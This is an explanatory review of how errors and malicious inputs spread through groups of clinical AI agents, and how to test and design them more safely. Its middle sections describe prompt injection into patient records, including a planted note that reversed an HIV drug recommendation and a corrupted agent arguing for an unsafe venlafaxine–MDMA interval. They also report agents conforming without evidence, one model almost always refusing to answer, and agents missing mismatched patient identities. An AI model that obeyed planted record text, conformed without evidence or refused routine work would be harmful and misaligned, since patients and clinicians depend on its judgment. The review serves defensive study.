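# Groups of clinical AI agents: how errors and malicious inputs spread through them, and how to build them more safely

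## What a group of clinical AI agents is and how a mistake travels through it

A clinical agent group, which papers in the field call a multi-agent system, is a set of AI programs (agents) that discuss one patient and return a joint decision, such as a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Each agent has a role, such as cardiologist, radiologist or chair of the discussion. The groups are modeled on multidisciplinary meetings, where specialists settle a difficult case together. Researchers build them in the hope that several agents will catch what one would miss. But agents can correct each other only by sending messages, and those messages can also spread mistakes.

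### From language model to agent group

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage with plausible words. If the passage is a patient's history followed by a question, the continuation is an answer. The same model can summarise a chart, draft a letter and answer exam questions without separate training for each task. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that its fluent output may contain unsupported or incorrect statements, and that it gives little insight into where a statement came from or how far to trust it.

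An agent is a large language model with a role, instructions and often tools. It reads inputs and produces messages or actions. According to *A Survey of LLM-based Agents in Medicine* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an agent differs from a bare model in that it can look up outside knowledge, plan a task in steps, and call other software. Most current agents also have some form of memory. When asked about a patient's potassium, an agent can fetch the last three results from the record and check the patient's drugs before answering, whereas a bare model answers without looking anything up.

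Agents with different specialist roles can be the same model with different prompts. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) built medical groups of five agents, all running on GPT-4o by default. They made an agent a specialist by prompting the model that it was a medical specialist in a given field, taking part in a team discussion. A cardiologist agent and a radiologist agent built this way have the same training and therefore the same gaps. Correlated errors are errors that agents tend to make on the same cases because they share a model, training data or inputs.

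An agent group, finally, is several agents that exchange messages and produce one joint decision.

### One patient, four steps

The patient and the group in this example are invented. The group's order of work follows *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), one of two designs that later experiments often reuse.

A 68-year-old man comes to the emergency department three weeks after a hip replacement. He is short of breath, his heart rate is 112 and his oxygen saturation is 90%. His doctors must not miss a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. His record contains the sentence "CT angiogram negative for pulmonary embolism", but that result is from an admission two years ago. A clinician copied the old note forward without its date, and nobody has scanned him this time. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that such copying is ordinary practice and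 that progress notes contain much text from earlier notes and other systems.

*Analysis.* Three agents, for cardiology, respiratory medicine and radiology, each read the whole record and write an analysis with a provisional answer. These answers are the initial votes, because no agent has yet read another's work. The cardiology agent proposes heart failure, and the respiratory agent proposes pneumonia. The radiology agent writes that imaging has excluded an embolism. This is false, but all three agents accept it, even though they disagree about the diagnosis. An agent can also make its own mistake at this step by overlooking the operation or inventing a finding.

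*Summary.* A summariser combines the three analyses into one report without reading the record. Suppose the respiratory agent remarked that the scan has no date. If the summariser leaves that remark out, the only doubt in the discussion is lost. The summary can also make the error look better supported than it is. The three agents all repeated one sentence from one note, but the report may say "all specialists agree that CT has excluded embolism", as if there were three findings.

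*Revision.* In a consultation round, the specialists read the report and either approve it or ask for changes. An agent that still had embolism on its list may drop it after reading that the other agents consider the matter closed. Changing an answer to match the others without new evidence is called conformity. The agent can look for the scan date again only if it has the record as well as the report.

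*Decision.* The chair, the agent that closes the discussion and issues the decision, reads the approved report and recommends antibiotics and a diuretic but does not recommend a scan. A clinician who reads only this output sees a recommendation with three specialist approvals and has less reason to doubt it than a single model's answer, even though the recommendation and the approvals all rest on one undated line.

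*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) calls such chains cascading errors, in which a flaw passes through dependent steps and compounds before a person intervenes. The paper adds that errors can do more harm once agents can act. A transcription error that used to produce a flawed note may lead straight to a medication order in an agent workflow.

### MedAgents and MDAgents

MedAgents uses a language model to answer multiple-choice medical questions. The model first names the relevant specialties and then plays an expert in each. In most tests, five experts analyze the question and two analyze the answer options. The option experts read the question experts' analyses before writing their own, so their views are not independent even at the start. The model then writes a summary report, and every expert votes yes or no on it. Experts who vote no propose changes, the model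 revises the report, and the experts vote again until all vote yes or the group has made five attempts. The model then picks the answer in a final call.

Two details of this procedure matter for safety. First, if an expert still objects on the fifth attempt, the model revises the report once more and passes it on, so the decision can rest on a version that no expert has voted on. Second, in the inputs that Tang and colleagues list for each call, the summariser receives only the analyses, and the voters receive only the report and their own specialty. The original question, with the patient's details, is not supplied again until the final decision, so no step between the first analyses and that decision compares the report with the case.

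The other design is MDAgents, from Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MDAgents*. It begins by asking how much discussion a case needs. A moderator agent, in the role of a general practitioner, rates the case as low, moderate or high in complexity, and a recruiter agent assembles the staff:

- A low-complexity case goes to one primary care agent, whose answer stands without review.
- A moderate case goes to a team of specialists. In each round the agents state whether they want to speak and to whom. If they do not agree, the moderator reads the discussion and writes feedback to each of them.
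- A high-complexity case passes through several teams in sequence, from initial assessment through diagnostics to a final review. Each team has a lead clinician and hands on a written report.

A decision-making agent then reads the route's output (one answer, a conversation or a stack of reports) and gives the final answer. The scheme saves effort on easy cases but relies on the moderator's first rating. If a dangerous case looks routine and is rated that way, only one agent works on it before the final decision. The man with the new hip could be such a case, since the moderator reads the same line about the negative scan as the other agents. On the route through several teams, each team builds on the earlier reports, so an early error reaches the final review with more reports based on it.

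The two papers tested their designs on exam questions and other public benchmarks. The most common is MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. A MedQA score is the share of questions answered correctly, and no patient's treatment depended on it. The cases are also shorter and tidier than real records, which are spread over many notes. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiments on these designs.

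### Who reads whom

The pattern of who can read and write to whom in a group is its topology. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, distinguish four, and Chen and colleagues built medical versions of each:

- In a shared pool, agents post their messages in one common place and read there what the others have posted.
- In a centralized group, the agents communicate mainly through one central agent, which coordinates them.
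- In a layered group, agents sit in levels and communicate within their level or with the neighbouring ones, so that work moves up to a last level.
- In a decentralized group, agents write directly to one another and no agent stands in the middle.

The topology also suggests how a group's answer is decided. When Chen and colleagues scored their groups on exam questions, they used the summarising agent's recommendation as the answer for the centralized and layered groups, and a majority vote for the other two.

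Working systems mix these patterns. In MDAgents, a team handling a moderately complex case is decentralized while its agents choose whom to address, and centralized when the moderator steps in. The hardest cases go through a chain of teams, which is a layered design. MedAgents sends everything through one report. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of clinical agents that sorted group designs by how the work flows. Pipelines, in which each agent hands its output to the next, made up 45%, groups under a supervising agent 36%, and voting schemes 9%, so free discussion among equals is not the usual design.

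The topology determines how far a false statement spreads at each turn. In a shared pool, every agent can see the statement as soon as it is posted. In a centralized group, it reaches the other specialists only if the leader repeats it, but it then carries the leader's authority.

### Accident or attack, and who still has clean input

Contamination is false or unsupported information that agents treat as true. It can get in by accident, as in the copied note, or because someone wants a particular wrong decision. It can also sit in different places. Common-source contamination is in something every agent reads, usually the patient record, so no agent has clean input. Single-agent contamination starts in one agent while the others still have clean input. The two distinctions are independent of each other, which gives four cases:

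| | Common-source | Single-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A clinician copies an old scan result into today's note | The radiology agent invents a scan result |
| Attack | Someone plants a false recommendation in the record | Someone alters one agent's instructions so that it argues for a harmful treatment |

In prompt injection, the best-studied attack on inputs, an attacker places text in the data a model reads in order to change its output. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. The planted text may tell the model to ignore earlier instructions and give a certain answer, or it may contain no command and look like a colleague's opinion to someone skimming the chart. Sakib and colleagues give the example of a newborn exposed to HIV, for whom MDAgents correctly recommended the preventive drug zidovudine. After the researchers added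 one note that cited an expert consensus, the group recommended reassurance and follow-up instead.

An injection in the record reaches every agent, while one in a document that only a single agent retrieves contaminates just that agent at first. For the design of a defence, this difference in reach matters more than whether anyone meant harm, as the case of the man with the hip replacement shows. If his record were clean and the radiology agent made up the negative scan, either of the other two agents could check the record, find no scan, and object. In the original case, the false sentence is in the record itself, so an agent that checks the claim there finds it confirmed. Only the rest of the record, including his recent operation and fast heart rate, still points to an embolism.

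Suppose three agents vote on each case, and each agent is wrong on one case in five. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together on about one case in ten (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104), so the majority is more accurate than any single agent. If their errors always fall on the same cases, the majority is wrong on one case in five, the same as a single agent. A false sentence in the record makes each agent less accurate and makes the agents more likely to be wrong on the same cases. Sakib and colleagues saw this in MDAgents running on the model Llama, where most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five without an attack and in almost two thirds with one.

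Clean input lets the other agents object to a false claim, but it does not guarantee that they will. Chen and colleagues print an exchange in which a user on the antidepressant venlafaxine asks how long to stop it before taking the drug MDMA. The researchers' own guidance is to avoid the combination altogether, and they give the necessary gap in days. One corrupted agent, in the role of a cardiologist, asserts that six hours are enough and that all specialists agree. The neurology agent answers that most guidelines recommend at least 24 hours, then concedes that the shorter gap might be possible. The leader's summary gives a range of 6 to 24 hours, with a warning about the lower end, so the false number stays in the group's advice despite the neurology agent's objection. This is one case, chosen as an illustration.

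Contamination in one agent can also spread to the others. In a design like MedAgents, this takes one step. If the summariser writes an invented scan into the report and the specialists vote on the report without the record, they all have the same contaminated input. Anyone judging such a system therefore has to check what each agent reads at every stage, because agents that started with clean input may no longer have it when they vote.

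### Clinical use in late 2026

Xu and colleagues found that hospitals' early deployments of AI agents were concentrated in administrative work such as note-taking, scheduling, billing and insurers' approvals. They graded 29 agents on a scale from E0, no peer-reviewed evaluation, to E3, evidence from a randomized or comparable trial that patients benefit. Twenty were at E0, and the other nine were at E1, which covers early observation, simulation and bench tests. The system they list that most resembles the groups described here is a Microsoft pilot that combines imaging, pathology, genomics and notes for tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists plan treatment. Their search ended in October 2025, so their review does not include newer pilots.

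Research has grown much faster than clinical evidence. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and provisionally included 557 studies of single medical agents and groups of agents. Most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert evaluations. Yi and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that found the same pattern. One found 20 studies of clinical agents but no prospective multicentre trials, and another found seven qualifying studies, only one of which involved deployment with real patients. A review of 32 studies of multi-agent systems in healthcare found that more than 60% were proofs of concept. Ardic (2026), in a short review published in November, still describes the evidence as largely technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual work, with relatively little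 prospective evaluation in routine care.

One exception is *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tested an agent group for acute stroke on retrospective and prospective cases from several centres and on cases from the literature. The group chose treatments in line with guidelines more often, and physicians who used it made more accurate decisions, especially junior doctors and those from other specialties. This is much closer to practice than an exam score, although more accurate decisions in a study don't necessarily mean better outcomes for patients.

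## Deciding whether a group is safer than a single model

The majority of three agents that err independently is right more often than any one of them, and the majority of a larger group is right more often still. If five such agents are each right 80% of the time, at least three of them are right 94.2% of the time (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵). This cuts the error rate from 20% to under 6% without training a better model. With eleven such agents, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, with juries in mind. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost never wrong.

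Both of Condorcet's conditions can fail in a group of language models, even though the argument seems to suit medicine, where specialists know different things and often notice what other doctors miss. One false sentence in the record can be enough to break the second condition.

### What the vote assumes

The gain from voting shrinks when the agents' answers are not independent. Suppose that in half the cases all five agents are certain to give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Voting adds nothing in those cases, so the group's overall accuracy is the average of 94.2% and 80%, about 87%, and half of the gain is lost. Five agents built from one model with different role prompts, all reading the same chart, could easily be less independent than that.

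If a false line in the record lowers each agent's accuracy from 80% to 40%, the majority is right in only about 32% of cases, even if the agents still err independently. That is worse than one agent reading the same record. Adding agents lowers the figure further, to about 25% with eleven. The 40% is an assumption, but it is plausible given how often the attack by Sakib and colleagues led most of a team to the same wrong answer.

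These sums treat all wrong votes as votes for the same answer. If wrong votes are split among several options, two correct votes can be enough to win, so a group does better than calculated. A planted recommendation removes that protection because it points every agent to one option.

If contamination is rare, the group is still the better choice on average. On these numbers, it does 14 points better than a single agent on clean records and 8 points worse on contaminated ones, so it falls behind only if contamination reaches about 63% of records. The average is a poor guide to the risk from an attack, though, because an attacker chooses which patient to target, and the group protects that patient less well than a single agent would.

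### How alike the errors of real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A group assembled from the best available models may therefore be especially likely to share errors.

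A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but correct answers were sometimes outvoted because the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models in the pool presumably explain part of the shortfall. A hospital can learn which of its models is best only by testing them, but once it has, it should not expect a vote among all of them to be more accurate than that model.

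Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse ensembles with ensembles of similar ability. The diverse ones gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though the difference was often small. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the comparison ensembles gave 9.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more questions without a majority answer. This could be a good trade in a clinic, provided that cases without a majority go to a clinician.

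### Agents in sequence

Few clinical groups vote, according to the count that Yi and colleagues cite, and in the more common pipeline, adding agents lowers accuracy instead of raising it. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Single Systems* that if five radiology agents act in sequence and each is 95% accurate, the whole chain is right in 77% of cases (0.95⁵). One of their scenarios is lung cancer staging, where one agent reads the CT, another the PET scan, a third adds blood tests and history, a fourth assigns the stage and a fifth proposes treatment.

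The 77% figure assumes that any one error spoils the result, that errors are independent, and that no later step catches them. If a check after each step caught half of that step's errors, the chain would be right in 88% of cases (0.975⁵). If all the errors fell on the same difficult patients, the chain would be right in 95% of cases, so correlated errors make a chain more reliable, even though they make voting less reliable.

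The figure also doesn't show that one model would do better, because a single model that stages the cancer in one answer has to get the same five things right. It is, however, a reason to avoid unnecessary handovers, such as a summary of a record short enough for every agent to read in full.

### The stroke study

The strongest clinical result in favour of a group comes from the stroke study, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which uses a pipeline of three agents. The first condenses the case. The second works through four diagnostic steps that neurologists, interventional radiologists and emergency physicians distilled from guidelines. The third must choose one of four options: a clot-dissolving drug, removal of the clot through a catheter, standard medical therapy, or "not an ischemic stroke".

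The researchers ran this pipeline on several models and compared each with the same model working alone. Averaged over the models, the share of cases with a hallucination (content the case does not support) fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. For the largest model, DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy of treatment recommendations rose from 68.5% to 83.0%. However, the researchers excluded patients with incomplete information or competing emergencies, for whom treatment decisions are hardest.

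No agent in this group votes, debates or objects, so the result provides little evidence about deliberation. The researchers also tested the parts separately. Guideline steps added 6.3 points to treatment accuracy over direct prompting, fixed answer options added 3.8 over free text, and the summary added 0.6. One prompt to one model could contain both the steps and the options, but the single model in the comparison had neither. It answered in free text, and an automated grader then inferred the treatment from its answer.

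That difference alone can change a score substantially. Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models on safety benchmarks and found that switching otherwise identical items between multiple-choice and open-ended format changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Those benchmarks did not test stroke care, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the stroke researchers changed the format and the number of agents at the same time, so their result is good evidence for giving a model guideline steps but only weak evidence for using more agents. On the study's other task, classifying the cause of the stroke, accuracy was 5.1 points lower with fixed options than with free text.

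In the study's prospective part, twelve physicians made treatment decisions with or without the system's output. With it, 88.6% of the decisions were correct, compared with 73.1% without it. The control physicians had no AI, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of a group from the benefit of a good single model.

### Conflicts between medicines

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, tested the single model more fairly. They used four cases in which treating one condition makes another worse, such as that of a woman on the blood thinner warfarin whose new antibiotic interacts with it. Four models handled each case in three ways. In the simplest, a general practitioner agent proposed a plan immediately. In the second, the same agent first listed the clinical goals and the conflicts between medicines.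 In the third, it made this list and then convened specialist agents, which discussed each conflict for up to five rounds, with a mediator if they could not agree.

The second set-up did about as well as the third. In the warfarin case, both replaced the antibiotic with one that avoids the interaction, whereas the plainest set-up left the interaction in place. So the improvement came from reasoning in steps, and the specialists added nothing. Working as a group did help one model in the case of a patient who needed urgent surgery soon after receiving a coronary stent. Mistral-Small covered three of the six recommended actions alone and five and a half as a group, including the drug that protects the patient from clots while he is off his usual medication for preventing them.

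The discussions also sometimes introduced inaccurate details. In an earlier version, the researchers convened the whole team at the start, had each specialist write a medication plan, and merged the plans. The teams grew too large, and the merged plans contained unnecessary medicines, which created new conflicts. Four cases are far too few to show that groups and single agents are equal, and the models are from 2024 and early 2025. The study's design is more useful than its findings because it separates the effect of structured reasoning from the effect of extra agents.

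### NOHARM and the value of a different reviewer

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for their benefit and for the harm of doing or omitting them. In 22.2% of cases, the worst of the 31 models in the first version gave advice that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors, so the typical dangerous answer leaves out a test or a referral. The study scored the models' advice and did not measure injuries to patients.

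In the groups, one model wrote a plan and one or two others revised it with instructions to reduce harm. The top five three-agent groups scored 8.0 points higher on the safety scale than the top five single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1). This comparison favours the groups because the researchers tested many more groups than single models, which gave the groups more chances to score high by luck. The last agent in the best group was LiSA 1.0, a clinical system that looks up medical sources before it answers, and the lookup may explain some of that group's success.

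Wu and colleagues revised the study in 2026 with newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its conclusions are more cautious: teaming did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer. In one comparison, they kept the final reviewer and the number of agents the same and varied only whether the reviewer read its own plan or another model's. Reviewing another model's plan beat reviewing its own by 2.6 points on average, which is roughly the benefit of adding a second kind of model when both sides have the same number of attempts. That gain is real but much smaller than 8.0 points, and the choice of final reviewer mattered more.

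Research on eye disease also favours mixed groups. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared 12 single models with three councils on 100 short written cases. Each council had four models, one acting as chair. The comparison supports combining different models, but not using five copies of one model in different roles.

### Better answers with worse reasons

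A group of agents can give better recommendations than a single model but worse reasons for them, and clinicians read both. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) measured both in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* They compared a single model with a panel of specialists under a moderator, a debate among three agents, and a layered group in which three agents propose answers, three refine them and one decides. Every agent in a group ran on the same model. They tested four models on three tasks of 200 items each: answering exam questions, answering questions about discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in patient summaries. A separate model then split each written rationale into single claims and marked those that contradicted the reference material, lacked support in it, or contradicted each other.

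The groups scored higher on the task itself in 23 of 36 comparisons, but some of the gains were small. The best group of DeepSeek agents answered 89.5% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 87.5% for the same model alone, a difference of four questions. Hallucination changed clearly in only 12 comparisons, decreasing in four and increasing in eight. All four decreases were with GPT-5.4-mini.

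Going from three agents to seven made almost no difference, but replacing the last agent with a stronger model made a large one. When GPT-5.4-mini made the final decision for a layered group running on Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker model, the share of contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the six weaker agents did not improve its result on this measure.

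Jang and colleagues counted unsupported statements but not missing ones. This matters for their panel design in particular, because its moderator discards any claim that only one specialist makes. That rule should remove some invented claims, but it would also remove a correct remark that only one specialist makes, such as that a scan has no date. Many of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a builder should measure both unsupported and missing statements before adopting such a rule. A broader audit, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), also warns against mistaking agreement among agents for sound clinical reasoning.

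It is not clear whether strong or weak models gain more from working in groups. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) held prompts, tools and computing budget constant across 260 configurations. The best predictor of whether a group would help was how well a single agent did on the task, and above a certain level, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. That threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of validation configurations, all of them on software and command-line tasks. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) suggests nearly the opposite, that capable models may benefit from complex workflows while weaker ones do better with simple prompts. Dividing the work among agents helped in some cases and had little effect or did harm in others, and the best system scored only 0.594 on a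 measure of how many of the clinical criteria an answer meets.

The two findings can both be true. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little left to gain, and a very weak model may not use what the other agents write. A hospital can't predict from either paper whether its own model would benefit from working in a group, so it has to compare the group with the single model on its own cases.

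### Recommendations that appear only in groups

A group may also recommend something that no member proposed alone. AI researcher Aman Sharma calls this "Emergent Misinformation Genesis" in a preprint. According to The Pioneer's *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study* (2026), Sharma ran nearly 4,800 trials, with about 97,000 interactions among models from several developers. In 30 to 56% of cases, the models together made recommendations that none had made individually. AI evaluators rated 70 to 87% of these recommendations as clinically dangerous. The study also recorded 74 critical drug interactions, including duplicate prescriptions of blood thinners and painkillers.

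The alarming part of this finding depends entirely on the evaluators, which were AI models. They had to make a clinical judgement about whether each new recommendation corrected an error or created a danger. If the usual severe error is an omission, an added recommendation may be the missing test. Automated grading can work. The NOHARM researchers compared their grader with 1,410 labels from three physicians, and it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But that grader only matched a model's advice to actions that specialists had already rated. Judging from scratch whether a recommendation is dangerous is harder, and The Pioneer mentions no clinicians who checked its labels.

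The 30 to 56% figure also needs a baseline. A single model asked the same question twice will often list something the second time that it left out the first. Without counting such additions in repeated runs of a single model, nobody can tell how many of the group's additions come from the discussion.

The 74 drug interactions are more concrete, and much rarer, at about 1.5 per 100 trials if each occurred in a separate trial. Merging separate plans is a plausible cause, since Wu and colleagues got redundant medicines when they merged specialists' plans in the medication-conflict study. The preprint does not establish how often groups give dangerous advice, but it identifies a failure worth testing for, in which two agents each add a reasonable drug and nobody checks the combined list.

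### When to build a group

A group of agents makes more model calls than a single answer does, so it has more chances to be right. For example, a group that produces five analyses, a summary, five votes and a final decision makes twelve calls. A fair test compares it with one model sampled about twelve times, taking the most common answer as the result, rather than with a single call. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs differ, and a vote over them already provides some of the benefit in Condorcet's arithmetic. The single model should also have the same record, guidelines, tools and answer format. The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because agents reread one another's messages. Counting tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) is more exact.

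If the group still does better, its advantage comes from the roles and the exchange between agents, but often little advantage is left. Jang and colleagues cite work by Tran and Kiela (2026) in which a single model with repeated sampling achieved much of the reported benefit of debate. Neither the stroke study nor the medication study made this comparison. NOHARM's comparison with self-review comes closest, and it favoured using a different model by 2.6 points.

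On this evidence, a reasonable rule starts with the strongest single model available, gives it guideline steps and a clear answer format, and adds agents only for a specific reason:

- **Many separate tasks.** *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy* (2026) gave models batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. With 80 tasks, a single agent handling all of them was right in 16.6%, while a system that gave each task to its own agent was right in 65.3% and used up to 65 times fewer tokens. These agents had no need to discuss anything. This is a reason to divide work, and 65.3% is still far too low for dosing without checks.
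- **Different information.** An agent that can read the scan itself, or query a drug-interaction database, can contradict the notes. An agent with another job title and the same notes mostly cannot. No study described here isolates this effect, so it remains an argument from how errors correlate.
- **A costly error that a second reader could catch.** The best-supported arrangement is a plan by one model and a review by a strong model from another developer, with the whole case in front of both.

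When only one model is available to answer one question about one record, sampling it repeatedly is a better starting point than using a group. A group should replace repeated sampling only after it has performed better on the hospital's own cases, with both options costing the same to run. The comparison should count harmful additions and omissions as well as correct answers. Neither option protects against a false statement in the record.

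## Finding where wrong information enters

To keep false statements out of a group of agents, a builder first has to find where they can enter. An input map is a table with one row per source, listing who can write to the source, which agents read it, whether those agents can see where its content came from, and whether anyone checks that content. The patient record needs several rows because it mixes text from doctors, laboratory machines, other hospitals and language models.

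### Drawing up an input map

The builder starts from the text the agents actually receive, because a design diagram may omit a summary or memory file that somebody added later. The builder runs a few test cases, saves the full input of every model call, and traces each passage back to the person, instrument or program that produced it. A potassium value in the laboratory system comes from an analyser, but the same value in a progress note comes from whoever typed or pasted it, so the builder lists the two sources separately.

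Each column is easy to fill in too generously:

- Writers include software and outsiders as well as staff. If the hospital files every letter it receives, anyone who can send a letter can write to the record.
- The list of readers has to cover each step separately, including the votes.
- An origin counts only if the agent receives it. A record system may store the author and time of every note, but a look-up tool that returns bare text drops both.
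- A check counts only if somebody compares the content with something else. A signature means that a clinician accepted the note, which is weaker than having verified each sentence.

To confirm which agents read which sources, the builder can put a harmless made-up phrase into each source in a test copy of the system, run the agents, and search their saved inputs for each phrase.

The map below is for an invented hospital. Its group of agents, like the one that missed the embolism, has cardiology, respiratory and radiology agents, a summariser and a chair. The hospital also uses an AI scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes.

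| Source | Who can write to it | Which agents read it | Can they see its origin? | Does anyone check its content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress notes | Clinicians, by typing or pasting | All three specialists | Author and date of the note, but not of pasted sentences | The author signs the note |
| Notes drafted by the scribe | The scribe, then the clinician who edits the draft | All three specialists | No, they look like any other note | The clinician reads the draft before signing |
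| Laboratory results | Analysers and laboratory staff | All three specialists, through a look-up tool | Yes, with time and patient number | The laboratory checks the measurement |
| Imaging reports | Radiologists | Radiology agent, through a look-up tool | Yes, with the date of the scan | A radiologist signs the report |
| Letters from outside | Anyone who can send the hospital a document | All three specialists | Only a sender's name in the text | Rarely |
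| Guideline library | Library staff and an automatic feed from publishers | Cardiology and respiratory agents | Title, but not version | Once, on upload |
| Stored memory | The agents | All agents, in later cases | No | Never |
| Summary of the discussion | The summariser | All three specialists and the chair | No | The specialists vote on it without the record |
| The group's earlier recommendations | The chair | All three specialists, once in the record | No, they look like consultation notes | The clinician who files them |

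The most urgent rows are the sources that every specialist reads and nobody checks, because a false statement in one of them can mislead every specialist (common-source contamination). In this hospital, those sources are the outside letters and the stored memory. The progress notes come next, since their only safeguard is a signature.

The map also helps builders find a source that can contradict a false one. The line about the negative CT angiogram is in the progress notes, but the imaging reports are dated and include no scan from this admission. Only the radiology agent can open those reports, so a builder who wants the line checked has to make that agent look for the original report.

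A false statement can also start inside a model. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, sort threats to agents into flaws within the agent, attacks from outside, and harm that arises through interaction. A finding that the radiology agent invents belongs to the first group. It has no row of its own in the map, but it appears there once the agent passes it on in the summary or in stored memory.

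### False statements in clinical notes

Copying notes forward makes records longer, but length and repetition alone seem to do little harm. In *AI in the Clinical DocumentationLoop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added passages copied from earlier notes to 300 hospital records, until the copies made up as much as half of the text. A model then summarised each hospital stay about as well as it had from the original record. But the copied text came from the same stay, so the experiment did not test old statements that are no longer true, such as a scan result from two years ago.

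In a survey reported in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) said they had found at least one error in their records. The figure includes wrong appointment details, and patients presumably miss many clinical errors, so it is only a rough sign that false entries are common.

Models often treat false details in their input as real. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) cites a 2025 study led by Mahmud Omar in which models produced fabricated clinical details at rates of 50–82% after researchers planted false ones. A later paper by Omar's team gives a range of 50–83%. These rates come from deliberate tests of single models, and newer models may do better.

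A larger study by the same team, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, compared how often 20 models accepted false medical information from different sources. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. One note, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie*, advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. According to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, the models accepted such recommendations in 46.1% of cases, but accepted health myths from Reddit in only 8.9%. Across all the material, the rate was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

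Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the wording of a claim matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The comparison with Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the claims differed as well as the wording. People have debunked common myths many times in the text that models learn from, but few have written about milk for a bleeding oesophagus. The models also accepted relatively few false claims in short scenarios that physicians wrote for the study, even though those scenarios used clinical language too.

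Better evidence comes from a part of the study where the researchers kept each claim the same and changed only how they introduced it. Acceptance rose when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim, and fell by almost 20 percentage points on average when it added that many people supported the claim. This matters for groups because their agents write to one another as specialists and may cite one another's authority.

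GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while some other models accepted more than 60%. Several models trained for medicine did worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it almost always refused to answer. A hospital that tests candidate models should count refusals as well as acceptances. It should also expect models to accept more false information in use than in such a test, because the researchers asked the models to look for false information, whereas an agent in a group usually reads a discharge note for some other purpose.

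### Records of the wrong patient

An agent with access to the record usually fetches data by calling a tool with a patient's number. If the number is wrong, or somebody has filed a document under the wrong patient, the agent receives genuine data about another person. The data are medically plausible, so clinical knowledge is little help in finding the mistake.

In *Clinical Agents Don't Care* (2025), Klang and colleagues tested whether agents notice mismatched patient identities. They gave each agent ten emergency department records from one patient and told it to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's record. The agent could enter "UNKNOWN" if it was unsure. They tampered with one of the ten records by swapping in another patient's header, changing one digit of the record number, or altering the age.

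Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in these tests and mostly copied the codes anyway. GPT-4.1 flagged the swapped headers in 17.4% of runs but never the subtler changes. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases.

The study measured how often agents miss a mismatch, but not how often a look-up returns the wrong patient, which depends on the hospital's software and filing. The agents' task was to copy codes, and an explicit instruction to compare identities might have helped them catch more mismatches.

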